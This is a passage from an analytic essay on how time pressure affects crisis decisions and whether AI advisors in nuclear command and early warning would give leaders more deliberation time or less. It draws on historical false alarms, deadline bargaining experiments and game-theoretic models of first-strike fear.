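The Trent affair began in November 1861, during the American Civil War, when a Union warship stopped a British mail steamer, the Trent, and took two Confederate envoys off it. A telegraph cable laid across the Atlantic in 1858 had failed within weeks, so the two governments had to communicate by ship, and the news took 19 days to reach London. The British government drafted an angry demand for the envoys' release, which Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened before it left. Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the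 envoys almost seven weeks after the seizure. With a working cable, Britain could have made its demand while Northern newspapers were still celebrating the capture.

Slow messages did harm in 1812. That June, the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that were one of America's main grievances. The United States declared war two days later, weeks before the news could arrive. A telegraph might have delivered the concession in time to prevent that war. In 1861 the message was a threat, and the delay gave tempers time to cool, so a telegraph might have caused a war. Faster communication could therefore help most when one side has already decided to give way.

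The telegraph also let governments supervise their diplomats more closely, although according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Under the Wire*, Nickles does not think diplomats always lost their independence as a result. When instructions take hours instead of weeks to arrive, an ambassador has less need to use his own judgement. Leaders in the capital make more of the decisions themselves, and they have to make them sooner.

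Public pressure can also build in a slow crisis. In *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making*, Vanderelst (1969) studied the sixteen weeks before the Spanish-American War of 1898. He argues that by 10 April Spain had conceded so much over Cuba that the United States could have secured the island's practical independence with time and patience. President McKinley had more time than Kennedy, but newspapers had inflamed the public and many Americans had already made up their minds. The war began later that month.

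### Why crisis data cannot settle the question

Famous cases may mislead, so it would be better to compare many crises. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's catalogue covers crises since 1918, but researchers cannot easily use it to test whether time pressure leads to violence. The International Crisis Behavior project, which compiles it, includes limited time to respond in its definition of a crisis, so the catalogue has no crises without time pressure for comparison. Paul explains that the project requires a "finite" time, not a "short" one. The catalogue therefore includes slow crises too, and researchers can still compare shorter crises with longer ones.

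That comparison has a selection problem, because a grave threat can both shorten the time to respond and make violence more likely. The invented figures below assume that time has no effect at all:

| Invented crises | Number | Turn violent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, grave threat | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Short, mild threat | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Long, grave threat | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Long, mild threat | 80 | 8 | 10% |

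Of the 100 short crises, 50 turn violent, compared with 20 of the 100 long ones. The difference arises because more of the short crises are grave. Grave crises turn violent equally often whether they are short or long, and so do mild ones. To find the effect of time, a researcher would have to compare crises that were equally dangerous at the start, which is hard to judge afterwards. A government that already wants war can also create time pressure by setting a deadline it expects its rival to miss, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914.

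Time pressure can also begin months before a war. In late 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for containing Iraq and wearing it down, which he thought might take a year or two. President George H. W. Bush replied, "I don't think there is time politically for that strategy." Paul argues that Bush feared losing the support of his allies and the American public. Leaders in this position believe they must act now or never, even though no attack is imminent. Better intelligence analysis would not have kept Bush's coalition together longer.

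The project's case studies are more encouraging. George reports that the quality of decisions in them often improved or stayed acceptable during a crisis. He adds that the researchers could not measure stress directly, so they could not easily tell moderate from acute stress. The project also took 23 hypotheses from studies of 1914, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis and tested them on Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973. More than two-thirds held up, which suggests that some of the patterns are not limited to those three cases.

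### Hurried people in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by deciding who has to hurry. In *Crisis Management*, a report for the American military, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed more than a hundred studies of decision-making. They treated a finding as established only if at least two sound studies supported it and it seemed to apply outside the laboratory. One finding that met this standard was that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives and are more likely to choose wrongly. They are also more likely to decide before they have to.

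Vanderelst cites an experiment that gives some idea of how large the effect can be. When Mackworth and Mackworth (1958) had people make five times as many decisions in the same amount of time, they made fifteen times as many errors. On average, then, each decision was three times as likely to be wrong.

Some pressure can help, however. Vanderelst describes another study in which teams became more productive when time pressure increased moderately, but did worse when it went from low to high. George describes the general pattern as an upside-down U, in which performance first rises with stress and then falls. The turning point varies with the person, the task and the group, and Shapiro and Gilbert listed it among the questions research had not settled.

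Time pressure does not necessarily make people reckless. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) had people choose between gambles for money, some under tight time limits. Time pressure did not change participants' willingness to take risks when they could only gain, and it made them take fewer risks when they could only lose. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, the effect depended on how the experimenters presented it. These results do not suggest that time pressure alone would make a leader in a crisis gamble on war rather than accept a certain loss.

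But choices about small sums of money are a poor guide to choices about war. George also warns that the participants in stress experiments are usually students, often working alone, whereas leaders have experience and advisers. In experiments like Kocher and colleagues', participants choose from options they are given, but in 1962 the two sides had to work out the terms of a settlement themselves. The finding that hurried people consider fewer alternatives therefore matters more for crises than whether they prefer safer gambles.

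### Why agreements come at deadlines

A deadline can also bring about a settlement. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker examined four experiments in which pairs of people bargained anonymously through computers over how to share the chance of winning a prize. If a pair had not agreed when time ran out, neither person got anything. A large share of the agreements came in the last few seconds. Changes to the experiments affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

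While time remains, each bargainer can hope the other will give in first, and conceding early gives up that chance. At the deadline, bargainers who keep waiting can no longer get a better offer and may lose the whole prize. Some pairs held out too long and got nothing. In a crisis, missing the deadline by a few minutes could start a war.

This helps explain the last weekend of the Cuban crisis. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer by the next day, and Khrushchev accepted in time. If Kennedy had allowed another week, the same settlement might have come a week later. An AI advisor that gave leaders more time would not necessarily get them a better agreement, and their forces would spend the extra days on alert.

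Deadlines work only if the other side can accept the demands. In the Trent affair, Britain gave the United States seven days to answer, and Lincoln could satisfy the main demand by releasing two men. In 1914, Austria-Hungary wrote its ultimatum so that Serbia would refuse part of it. Serbia accepted most of the terms within the 48-hour deadline, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway.

### Four days in May 2025

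On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Over the next three days the two nuclear powers attacked each other with drones, artillery and missiles. By the morning of 10 May they were striking each other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed to stop.

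The United States, India and Pakistan disagree about why the ceasefire happened. President Trump announced it, credited American mediation and later said he had used trade as a threat. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, thanked him. India said a Pakistani general had phoned his Indian counterpart and the two had agreed to the ceasefire directly. It also said trade had not come up in its talks with Washington. Indian officials think their strikes on Pakistan's air bases persuaded Pakistan to call, while Pakistani officials credit their own retaliation for the ceasefire.

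It is also unclear how close the conflict came to involving nuclear weapons. On 10 May Pakistan's military said that Sharif had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no such meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been intended to bring in the United States, or it may have meant very little.

The conflict shows that a fast exchange of strikes between nuclear powers can stop within days. But although the fighting was short, India's leaders had 15 days between the attack and their first strikes to choose targets and decide how far to go. If American pressure mattered, the ceasefire also depended on having enough time for phone calls between capitals. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, told Reuters later that month that in a future conflict other countries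 might have too little time to intervene.

### The cost of each extra day

Long crises give accidents more opportunities to happen, as the lost and downed U-2s of 1962 showed.

Suppose that each day on alert carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The chance of getting through thirteen days without an accident is 0.99 to the power of 13, or about 0.88, so the chance of at least one accident is about 12 per cent. Over four days it is about 4 per cent.

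The daily figure is invented, but it illustrates how much extra time must improve a leader's decision to offset the added risk of an accident. Suppose a leader with four days has a 20 per cent chance of choosing war, and treat a serious accident as equally bad. The chance of avoiding both is 0.96 × 0.80, or about 77 per cent. A leader with thirteen days does equally well only if careful thought cuts the chance of choosing war to about 12 per cent. Most accidents do not lead to war, so a smaller reduction would actually be enough.

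The risk also varies from day to day. If the first six of the thirteen days carry no risk because neither side is on alert, the total risk falls to about 7 per cent. Time is therefore less risky before the forces mobilise than afterwards, and Kennedy had several days before mobilisation because he kept his discovery secret.

Long crises also exhaust the people making the decisions. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, wrote of "how brutally physical and mental fatigue can numb the good sense" of normally articulate men. A senior official from the Kennedy administration told George in 1984 that two important members of ExComm had become passive under the strain and could no longer do their jobs, so their colleagues took over their duties. Israel's army chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, was also unable to work for a time during the long crisis before the war of June 1967. In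 both cases others noticed and had time to step in. If a leader broke down in a crisis that lasted minutes, others might not have time to step in.

### When extra time helps

Extra time probably helps most near the start of a crisis. George explains that people often meet bad news with denial or blame and recover their judgement later, if they have time. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, President Truman first blamed his Republican opponents and then settled down to deal with the problem. A leader who must act within an hour may act on that first reaction. Extending a deadline from an hour to two days can therefore change a decision more than extending it from two weeks to four.

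Leaders also have to be willing to use the time. George describes some officials who tell themselves they don't have to decide yet and then stop looking for information or making plans, and others who rush to a choice just to end the strain. An AI advisor could give either kind of leader more time without improving the decision. In Vienna in 1914, more time would have helped only if the government had been willing to consider alternatives to war with Serbia.

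When leaders are still undecided, a few days can let them develop an option that wasn't ready at the start and check whether the enemy is as close to attacking as they fear. An AI advisor that warned them earlier could give them those days before either side had mobilised. If it only helped them delay a decision once both armies were on alert, the delay would increase the risk of an accident, and they might not use the extra time.

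## How could AI analysis give leaders more time?

An AI advisor could increase deliberation time, D, by changing any of the other terms in D = W − A − C. It could lengthen the crisis window, W, by opening it earlier, or shorten the time taken by analysis, A, or by communication and execution, C. It could also show leaders that they have more time than they feared, which would not change any deadline but may stop them from rushing.

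### Noticing preparations sooner

The largest gains would come from earlier warning. In Blair's timetable for a Russian missile attack, cutting the time for analysis to zero would add at most 9 minutes to the 7 the president has to decide. If an AI advisor detected preparations for the attack a day before launch, the president would gain 1,440 minutes.

Preparations for war leave traces in many places, and each trace may look harmless on its own. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, has announced plans for. It would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. A system like this might have raised the alarm over Cuba in September 1962.

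The earlier a warning comes, the less certain it usually is. Troops loading missiles onto trucks may be starting a war or an exercise. A leader who hears that an attack is possible next week can use the time to order more photographs or question the rival privately. If she puts her forces on alert instead, the extra days add to the risk of an accident. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion with two former American officials, host Jordan Schneider suggested that the best case for AI might be reducing risk in peacetime or during a period of heightened warning. He thought the situation was already terrible once a president had five minutes to choose a war plan.

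### Checking a warning

Once a warning has arrived, checking it faster can leave leaders more time to decide what to do. In a 2025 debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening is a minute less for judgement. If computers can recognise a missile and calculate its path faster, she said, they "expand the decision space" for the decision-maker.

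Agahi describes several ways AI analysis could give leaders more time. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Another system could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches. A third could look for odd sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, add that better early warning would also make a government less likely to miss a real attack.

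How much time these tools would save depends on what takes time now, which the false alarms of the Cold War give some idea of.

### The exercise tape of 1979

On 9 November 1979, somebody at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, fed a test scenario into the live warning system. UPI (2019) attributes the error to a lieutenant colonel who loaded a war-games tape. The computer reported the exercise to other command centres as a real attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines.

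Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described what happened next in a memorandum to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within sixty seconds they noticed that the data did not match NORAD's display. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. Officials held a Threat Assessment Conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, they concluded that the attack was not real.

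Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he wanted to reassure the president that the system was sound.

Six minutes could have used up all the time a president had to decide. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the passage. Gates may have some details of that night wrong, but his range is consistent with the seven minutes in Blair's timetable.

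An AI system connected to both the display and the sensors could have found the mismatch in a second or two. Officials found it within a minute, so most of the time AI could have saved was in the five minutes they then took to agree on what it meant. A system connected only to NORAD's computer would have analysed the exercise tape faster and wrongly confirmed an attack.

Officers caught the error because they could see the sensor data without going through the computer that had gone wrong. An AI advisor that merged every source into one picture could remove this protection, unless it showed its users where the sources disagreed.

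### Other American alarms

On the night of 14 March 1980 the United States detected missile launches from a Soviet site in the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), Brzezinski's military assistant, told him in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officials determined that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Better software could have narrowed the area sooner, but it would still have needed time to track the missile, because a missile's landing point becomes clearer as it flies.

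AI could have helped more on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a real incoming space object but misclassified it as a submarine-launched missile. This error also led to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive. Northrop Grumman designed its software to prevent this kind of misclassification.

People can also get faster at handling false alarms without AI's help. On 3 June 1980 computers again reported an attack that no sensor had detected, and officials convened another conference. Three days later the computers produced nearly the same data. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officials contained the second alarm without a conference, although some bomber crews had already started their engines.

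### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount, he believed a computer error had caused the alarm and decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds and registered it as rocket exhaust.

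Petrov could not make the check that had exposed the American error in 1979, because Soviet ground radars would not have detected the missiles until they had flown much further. He later explained he had not expected the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Soviet computers analysed the signal quickly but mistook sunlight for rockets, so more speed would have helped only with a better method of telling them apart. A system trained on the heat of real launches might have recognised the sunlight and cleared the alarm in seconds.

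### A worked example: the alarm and the deadline

The numbers in this example are invented. Officers take 3 minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, and a leader has 6 minutes after an alarm to decide. Sometimes the officers will still be checking when her time runs out.

To calculate how often, assume that officers always have the same chance of resolving an open alarm in the next minute, however long they have already worked on it. Resolution times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If t is the time until the deadline and m is the average time to resolve an alarm:

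**Share still unresolved at the deadline = e^(−t/m)**

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Without AI, t/m is 6/3 = 2, and e to the power −2 is 0.135.

| Invented case | Average time to resolve | Deadline | Deadline ÷ average | Unresolved at deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 | 13.5% |
| AI halves the average | 1.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 | 1.8% |
| AI halves the average, deadline also halves | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 | 13.5% |

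Of 1,000 false alarms, about 135 would still be unresolved when the leader without AI had to choose. If AI let her officers work twice as fast and the deadline stayed the same, about 18 would be unresolved. If the deadline also halved, perhaps because her rival had AI too, the number would return to about 135. The number depends on the ratio of the deadline to the average time needed to resolve a false alarm, not on the minutes saved alone.

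The exponential assumption probably overstates the benefit of long delays. Officers clear easy alarms quickly, so an alarm still unresolved after five minutes is likely to be hard. Some evidence, such as radar data, also arrives at a fixed time, and faster analysis cannot make it arrive sooner.

An average of 3 minutes may be too short, however. The conferences of November 1979 and March 1980 took about 6 and 5 minutes. If the average were 6 minutes and the leader had 6 minutes to decide, about 37 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. If AI halved the average, this would fall to 13.5 per cent. AI would therefore resolve an extra 23 false alarms in every hundred before the deadline, compared with 12 when starting from an average of 3 minutes.

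A leader with missile submarines at sea can let the deadline pass while an alarm is still unresolved, but false alarms still matter because they keep happening. After the 1979 incident, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that false alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent about them, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

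### Drafting options and sending orders

Staff also spend part of A preparing options. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, described this delay at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). If the president told him what he wanted done, Cotton said, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. He wanted AI to process intelligence and track the state of his forces.

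That saving would matter mainly in crises that last hours or days. During a missile attack, the president chooses from plans that the military prepared long before, and Blair's timetable allows about a minute to describe the threat and the options. In a slower crisis, the prepared plans may all be unsuitable, and leaders often ask for new options after seeing the first ones. Three requests would take six hours if each answer took two hours, but only six minutes if each took two minutes. Leaders may also be more willing to ask about unusual options when answers come quickly.

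An AI advisor could also work out when each option expires. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) points out that many courses of action would work only within certain periods. A president who knew that one option would expire in an hour and another in two days could decide on the first and keep thinking about the second.

AI could also shorten C. At the panel TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should find the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not do this with some channels compromised and signals going in many directions.

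If sending a launch order takes a minute less, the president can wait a minute longer before giving it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that shortening the steps needed to launch can give leaders more time to weigh ambiguous information. They also call automation a double-edged sword. The same speed lets a president launch sooner, and a rival cannot easily tell which use he intends.

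### Seeing what the rival can do

Leaders who overestimate what a rival can do may hurry without need, as Europe's governments did in 1914.

Suppose a president believes that a rival can fire its missiles in 12 hours. An AI advisor studies images of the fuel trucks and crews and finds that preparation will take at least 48. W was 48 hours all along, but the president would have planned for 12, so correcting her estimate gives her 36 more hours that she is willing to use. The analysis could also show that she has less time than she thought, which would at least warn her not to delay a decision.

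Governments could do some of this work before a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz mention using AI to find nuclear production facilities and deployments in satellite images, in order to verify arms control agreements. A government that already knew how many missiles its rival had, and where, would have less to find out once a crisis began.

Images reveal capabilities better than intentions. A photograph can show that a missile has no fuel, but not whether the rival's leader wants to fire it. The same images might help a government destroy the missiles. Shanahan's warning about tracking submarines applies here, because a clearer view for one side can make the other afraid to wait.

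### What American commanders want and what they are building

American commanders often describe the benefit of AI as speed. In his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton said his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex, time-sensitive situations. He promised "faster and better decisions" and insisted that a human would make them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported that he said AI could give leaders more "decision space", but the official transcript has "decision advantage".

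A leader may gain a decision advantage just by deciding before the enemy does, without gaining the room to think that more decision space provides. In March 2025 testimony quoted by Shanahan, Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Neuman likewise called speed probably the most critical thing. These statements support quicker decisions at least as much as longer deliberation. They are also hard to test because much of nuclear command is secret and "AI" can refer to many different systems, according to 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*.

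The plans made public so far are modest. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use, but he thought it would almost certainly be used in related systems, such as intelligence and conventional weapons. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work on protecting nuclear command from cyberattack continued, but the department gave higher priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, listed AI among the technologies the Pentagon was integrating as it modernised its forces (Defense Daily, *STRATCOM*).

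Even a determined effort would take time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), some estimates put American nuclear command at more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cotton complained in his keynote that incompatible data formats and slow approvals kept his command from using all its data.

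Policy may also limit how much time AI can save. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, told ChinaTalk that this should not keep AI out of early warning, where he expects it to be hugely beneficial. But under such a promise a person must still review a critical warning before it reaches the president, which uses some of the time the software saved.

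### Faster checks can bring new errors

An AI system can resolve an alarm quickly but wrongly. Neuman warned that AI is only as good as the data it receives, and that users couldn't trust its results if that data were corrupted. Shanahan worries that an error in one model could spread through connected systems, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were seeing. If the same model interpreted both satellite and radar data, one flaw could make the two sources appear to confirm each other. Such a flaw could have hidden the mismatch that officers noticed in 1979.

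The worked example shows roughly how much error would cancel the gain. Suppose the AI that halves the average time also reports some false alarms as real attacks. If such a report were no more dangerous than an unresolved alarm, the leader would still be better off with AI if it made this mistake in fewer than about 12 per cent of false alarms. But a president is more likely to launch after hearing that an attack is confirmed than after hearing that officers are still checking. If a wrong confirmation is ten times as dangerous as an unresolved alarm, the limit falls to about 1.2 per cent.

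Agahi cites the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran as an example of the danger of poorly verified AI assessments. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about flawed intelligence, and faster targeting leaves less time to find errors in it.

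### No nuclear war to learn from

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, opposed Mineiro in the 2025 debate. He asked what data anyone could use to train an AI system for nuclear war, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. He expected such a system to work well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything it had encountered. By then, people might have stopped checking it because of its good record. His point about training data applies even if people keep checking the system.

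The objection is weaker for some tasks than for others. Countries test missiles regularly, so an AI system can learn from many real launches what a missile looks like and how it flies. It has no examples of a large nuclear attack, and very few of the political crises that might lead to one. It could therefore have learned to recognise a test launch like the one in March 1980 more easily than to judge, as Petrov did, how a nuclear war would begin. Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on the political and military context.

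Scharre's claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations fits narrow pattern-recognition software better than a general advisor that can reason about unfamiliar events. But a president would still not know how far to trust a general advisor, because nobody could measure how often its judgements were right in a real nuclear crisis. If the president asked staff to repeat its work, they would lose much of the time the advisor had saved.

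### Spending the saved time on speed

Commanders may also use the time saved to act sooner. *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, an American defence research institute, predicts that when armed forces build AI into command, "decision timelines compress" and the advantage shifts to whoever can keep up. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command for the British government, found that AI can speed up operations and support decisions, but that more connected command systems can raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. It judged that current trends are, on balance, potentially destabilising.

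Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time depends partly on who sets the deadline. When missiles are already in the air, their flight time sets it, so the president can use the minutes saved unless his advisers press him to decide sooner. In a conventional campaign, a commander often chooses when to strike. If AI cuts the planning of an attack from two days to two hours, he can spend the remaining time looking for mistakes or considering a settlement, but he can also attack almost two days earlier. His political leaders would gain time only if they told him to wait.

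## Why might the time saved disappear when both sides have AI advisors?

Political leaders will find it harder to tell a commander to wait if the rival's planners can also prepare an attack in two hours. When preparations took two days, a government that saw none in the morning could expect no attack that night. With AI on both sides, it could count on only two hours without one. This pressure exists even if the rival doesn't intend to attack, because the government has to plan for what the rival could do. An AI advisor can therefore save its own leaders time on analysis while leaving the other side's leaders less time to decide.

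How much of the saved time the two sides lose depends on how much either would gain by moving first and how much each fears that the other will.

### Reciprocal fear and the security dilemma

The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of fear in a paper for the research organisation RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think Schelling is about to shoot, and shoot first. Schelling may guess the burglar thinks this, and shoot for that reason. Two governments that don't want a war can end up in the same position if surprise gives an advantage.

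The security dilemma, an idea associated with the political scientist Robert Jervis, works more slowly than reciprocal fear. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to threaten them. A government may buy an AI advisor to give its leaders longer to think. But the same advisor lets its forces attack sooner, so the rival buys one too, and both may end up with less time than they had before. This helps explain why both sides acquire, in peacetime, the speed that reciprocal fear might lead them to use in a crisis.

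### The waiting game

A small game shows how much trust waiting requires. Two governments each choose to wait or act, without knowing what the other will do. Acting means taking an irreversible step, such as an air strike. The invented payoffs below are for one government, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 4 | 0 |
| Government acts | a | 1 |

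The letter a stands for the payoff from acting alone. As a increases, so does the first-move advantage, which is what a side gains by acting before its rival instead of waiting.

Let p be the chance, in the government's opinion, that its rival will wait. Waiting is worth 4p on average, because it brings 4 if the rival waits and nothing if the rival acts. Acting is worth ap + (1 − p). Waiting is at least as good when 4p ≥ ap + 1 − p. Collecting the terms with p gives (5 − a)p ≥ 1, so for any a below 5:

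**p ≥ 1/(5 − a)**

| Payoff from acting alone (a) | Lowest believed chance that the rival waits at which waiting is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 2 | One third |
| 3 | One half |
| 3.5 | Two thirds |
| 4 | Waiting is never strictly better |

At a = 4, a government that is certain its rival will wait does equally well by waiting or acting. If it has any doubt, acting is better. Above 4, acting is better whatever the rival does, so both governments act and get 1, although they would each have got 4 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Below 4, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do.

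Suppose both leaders think there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will wait. At a = 2, this is enough for both to wait. If AI raises a to 3.5 for both, each needs a 67 per cent chance to justify waiting, so both act, even though neither has become more hostile or less trusting. Once each realises that the other is making the same calculation, 60 per cent starts to look too high.

Schelling gives the same rule in a footnote, as the ratio between the loss from mistakenly attacking (here 4 − a) and the loss from mistakenly not attacking (here 1). Faster analysis helps a leader in this game only if it changes one of those losses or her estimate of what the rival will do.

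### Small doubts about the other side

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) studies how much doubt it takes to end a peace. In its model, two groups choose in every period whether to stay at peace or attack, and each has two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The pre-emptive motive is what it would save by fighting at once instead of suffering a surprise attack. If the 4 in the waiting game stands for the value of lasting peace, the predatory motive is a − 4 and the pre-emptive motive is 1 − 0.

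When both sides know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as a is no higher than 4. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each side its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Each now has to allow for the chance that the other's estimate is low enough to make it attack, and that the other has the same worry. Peace then survives only if the two motives add up to less than zero:

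**(a − 4) + (1 − 0) < 0, so a < 3**

Between 3 and 4, two governments that both prefer peace can go to war because neither is quite sure how the other sees the situation. This can happen however small the inaccuracies in their estimates become. Two excellent AI advisors with different training and sensors would still not give their leaders identical estimates.

The model leaves out negotiation, and real leaders don't follow the long chain of reasoning it assumes, so 3 is a rough boundary at best. Its main lesson for AI is that a rise in the first-move advantage can be dangerous well before a surprise attack becomes better than peace.

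The model also implies that unequal military strength can make peace easier, a result that remains in the published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010). If one side is far stronger, striking first makes little difference to either side, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. The weaker side must still have enough weapons to deter an attack. An advantage in speed might not have the same effect, because speed makes surprise possible.

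### How AI could raise the gain from moving first

The most direct way for AI to raise a is to find targets that a rival thought it had hidden. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American "left of launch" operations, which would disable a rival's missiles before it fires them. It reports that the armed forces are increasingly using AI to predict launches and identify what they could disable. The article expresses concern that this will make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces easier to order.

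Its main example is the 2026 war against Iran, in which American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader and much of the security leadership. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the war is weak evidence about attacking a country that has them. But other leaders may now worry that they would not survive a first strike long enough to respond, which gives them a reason to act sooner or to authorise subordinates in advance.

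*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how tempting a nuclear first strike is. Let q be the chance that the strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate. D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of carrying it out. If waiting keeps the peace and changes nothing, a first strike pays only when the prize is worth more than

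**[I + (1 − q)D] / q**

With invented values of I = 1 and D = 100, the results are:

| Chance that the first strike disarms the rival (q) | Prize needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | About 12 |

At 10 per cent, the prize would have to be worth nine times the damage of nuclear retaliation, and no dispute is worth that much. At 90 per cent, it would have to be worth only about an eighth of that damage, and a frightened leader might persuade herself that it was.

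A 90 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's missiles is very hard to reach, however. If the rival has 40 missiles and a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 per cent against each missile. In 1962 Kennedy's general told him a strike would destroy 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy kept to the blockade.

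A secure second-strike force lowers a, because an attacker must expect retaliation, and makes waiting less dangerous for its owner. If such forces on both sides reduced a to 1.5 and raised the payoff for the side caught waiting from 0 to 0.5, waiting would be a leader's better choice as long as she thought her rival more than 17 per cent likely to wait. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory." ChinaTalk's guests discussed whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, which would undo both improvements at once.

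### More decisions, more chances for error

Schelling found that fears do not multiply between two calculating players when each worries about what the other is worried about, though he had begun with the idea that they do. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. Both players wait if both chances are low enough, and both attack if either is too high. Thinking about the other's fears does not increase these chances.

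But he then let the players take turns, and in that version speed matters. If each turn carries the same small chance of a mistaken attack, the total chance of one rises with the number of turns. With enough turns, the player who goes first attacks at once.

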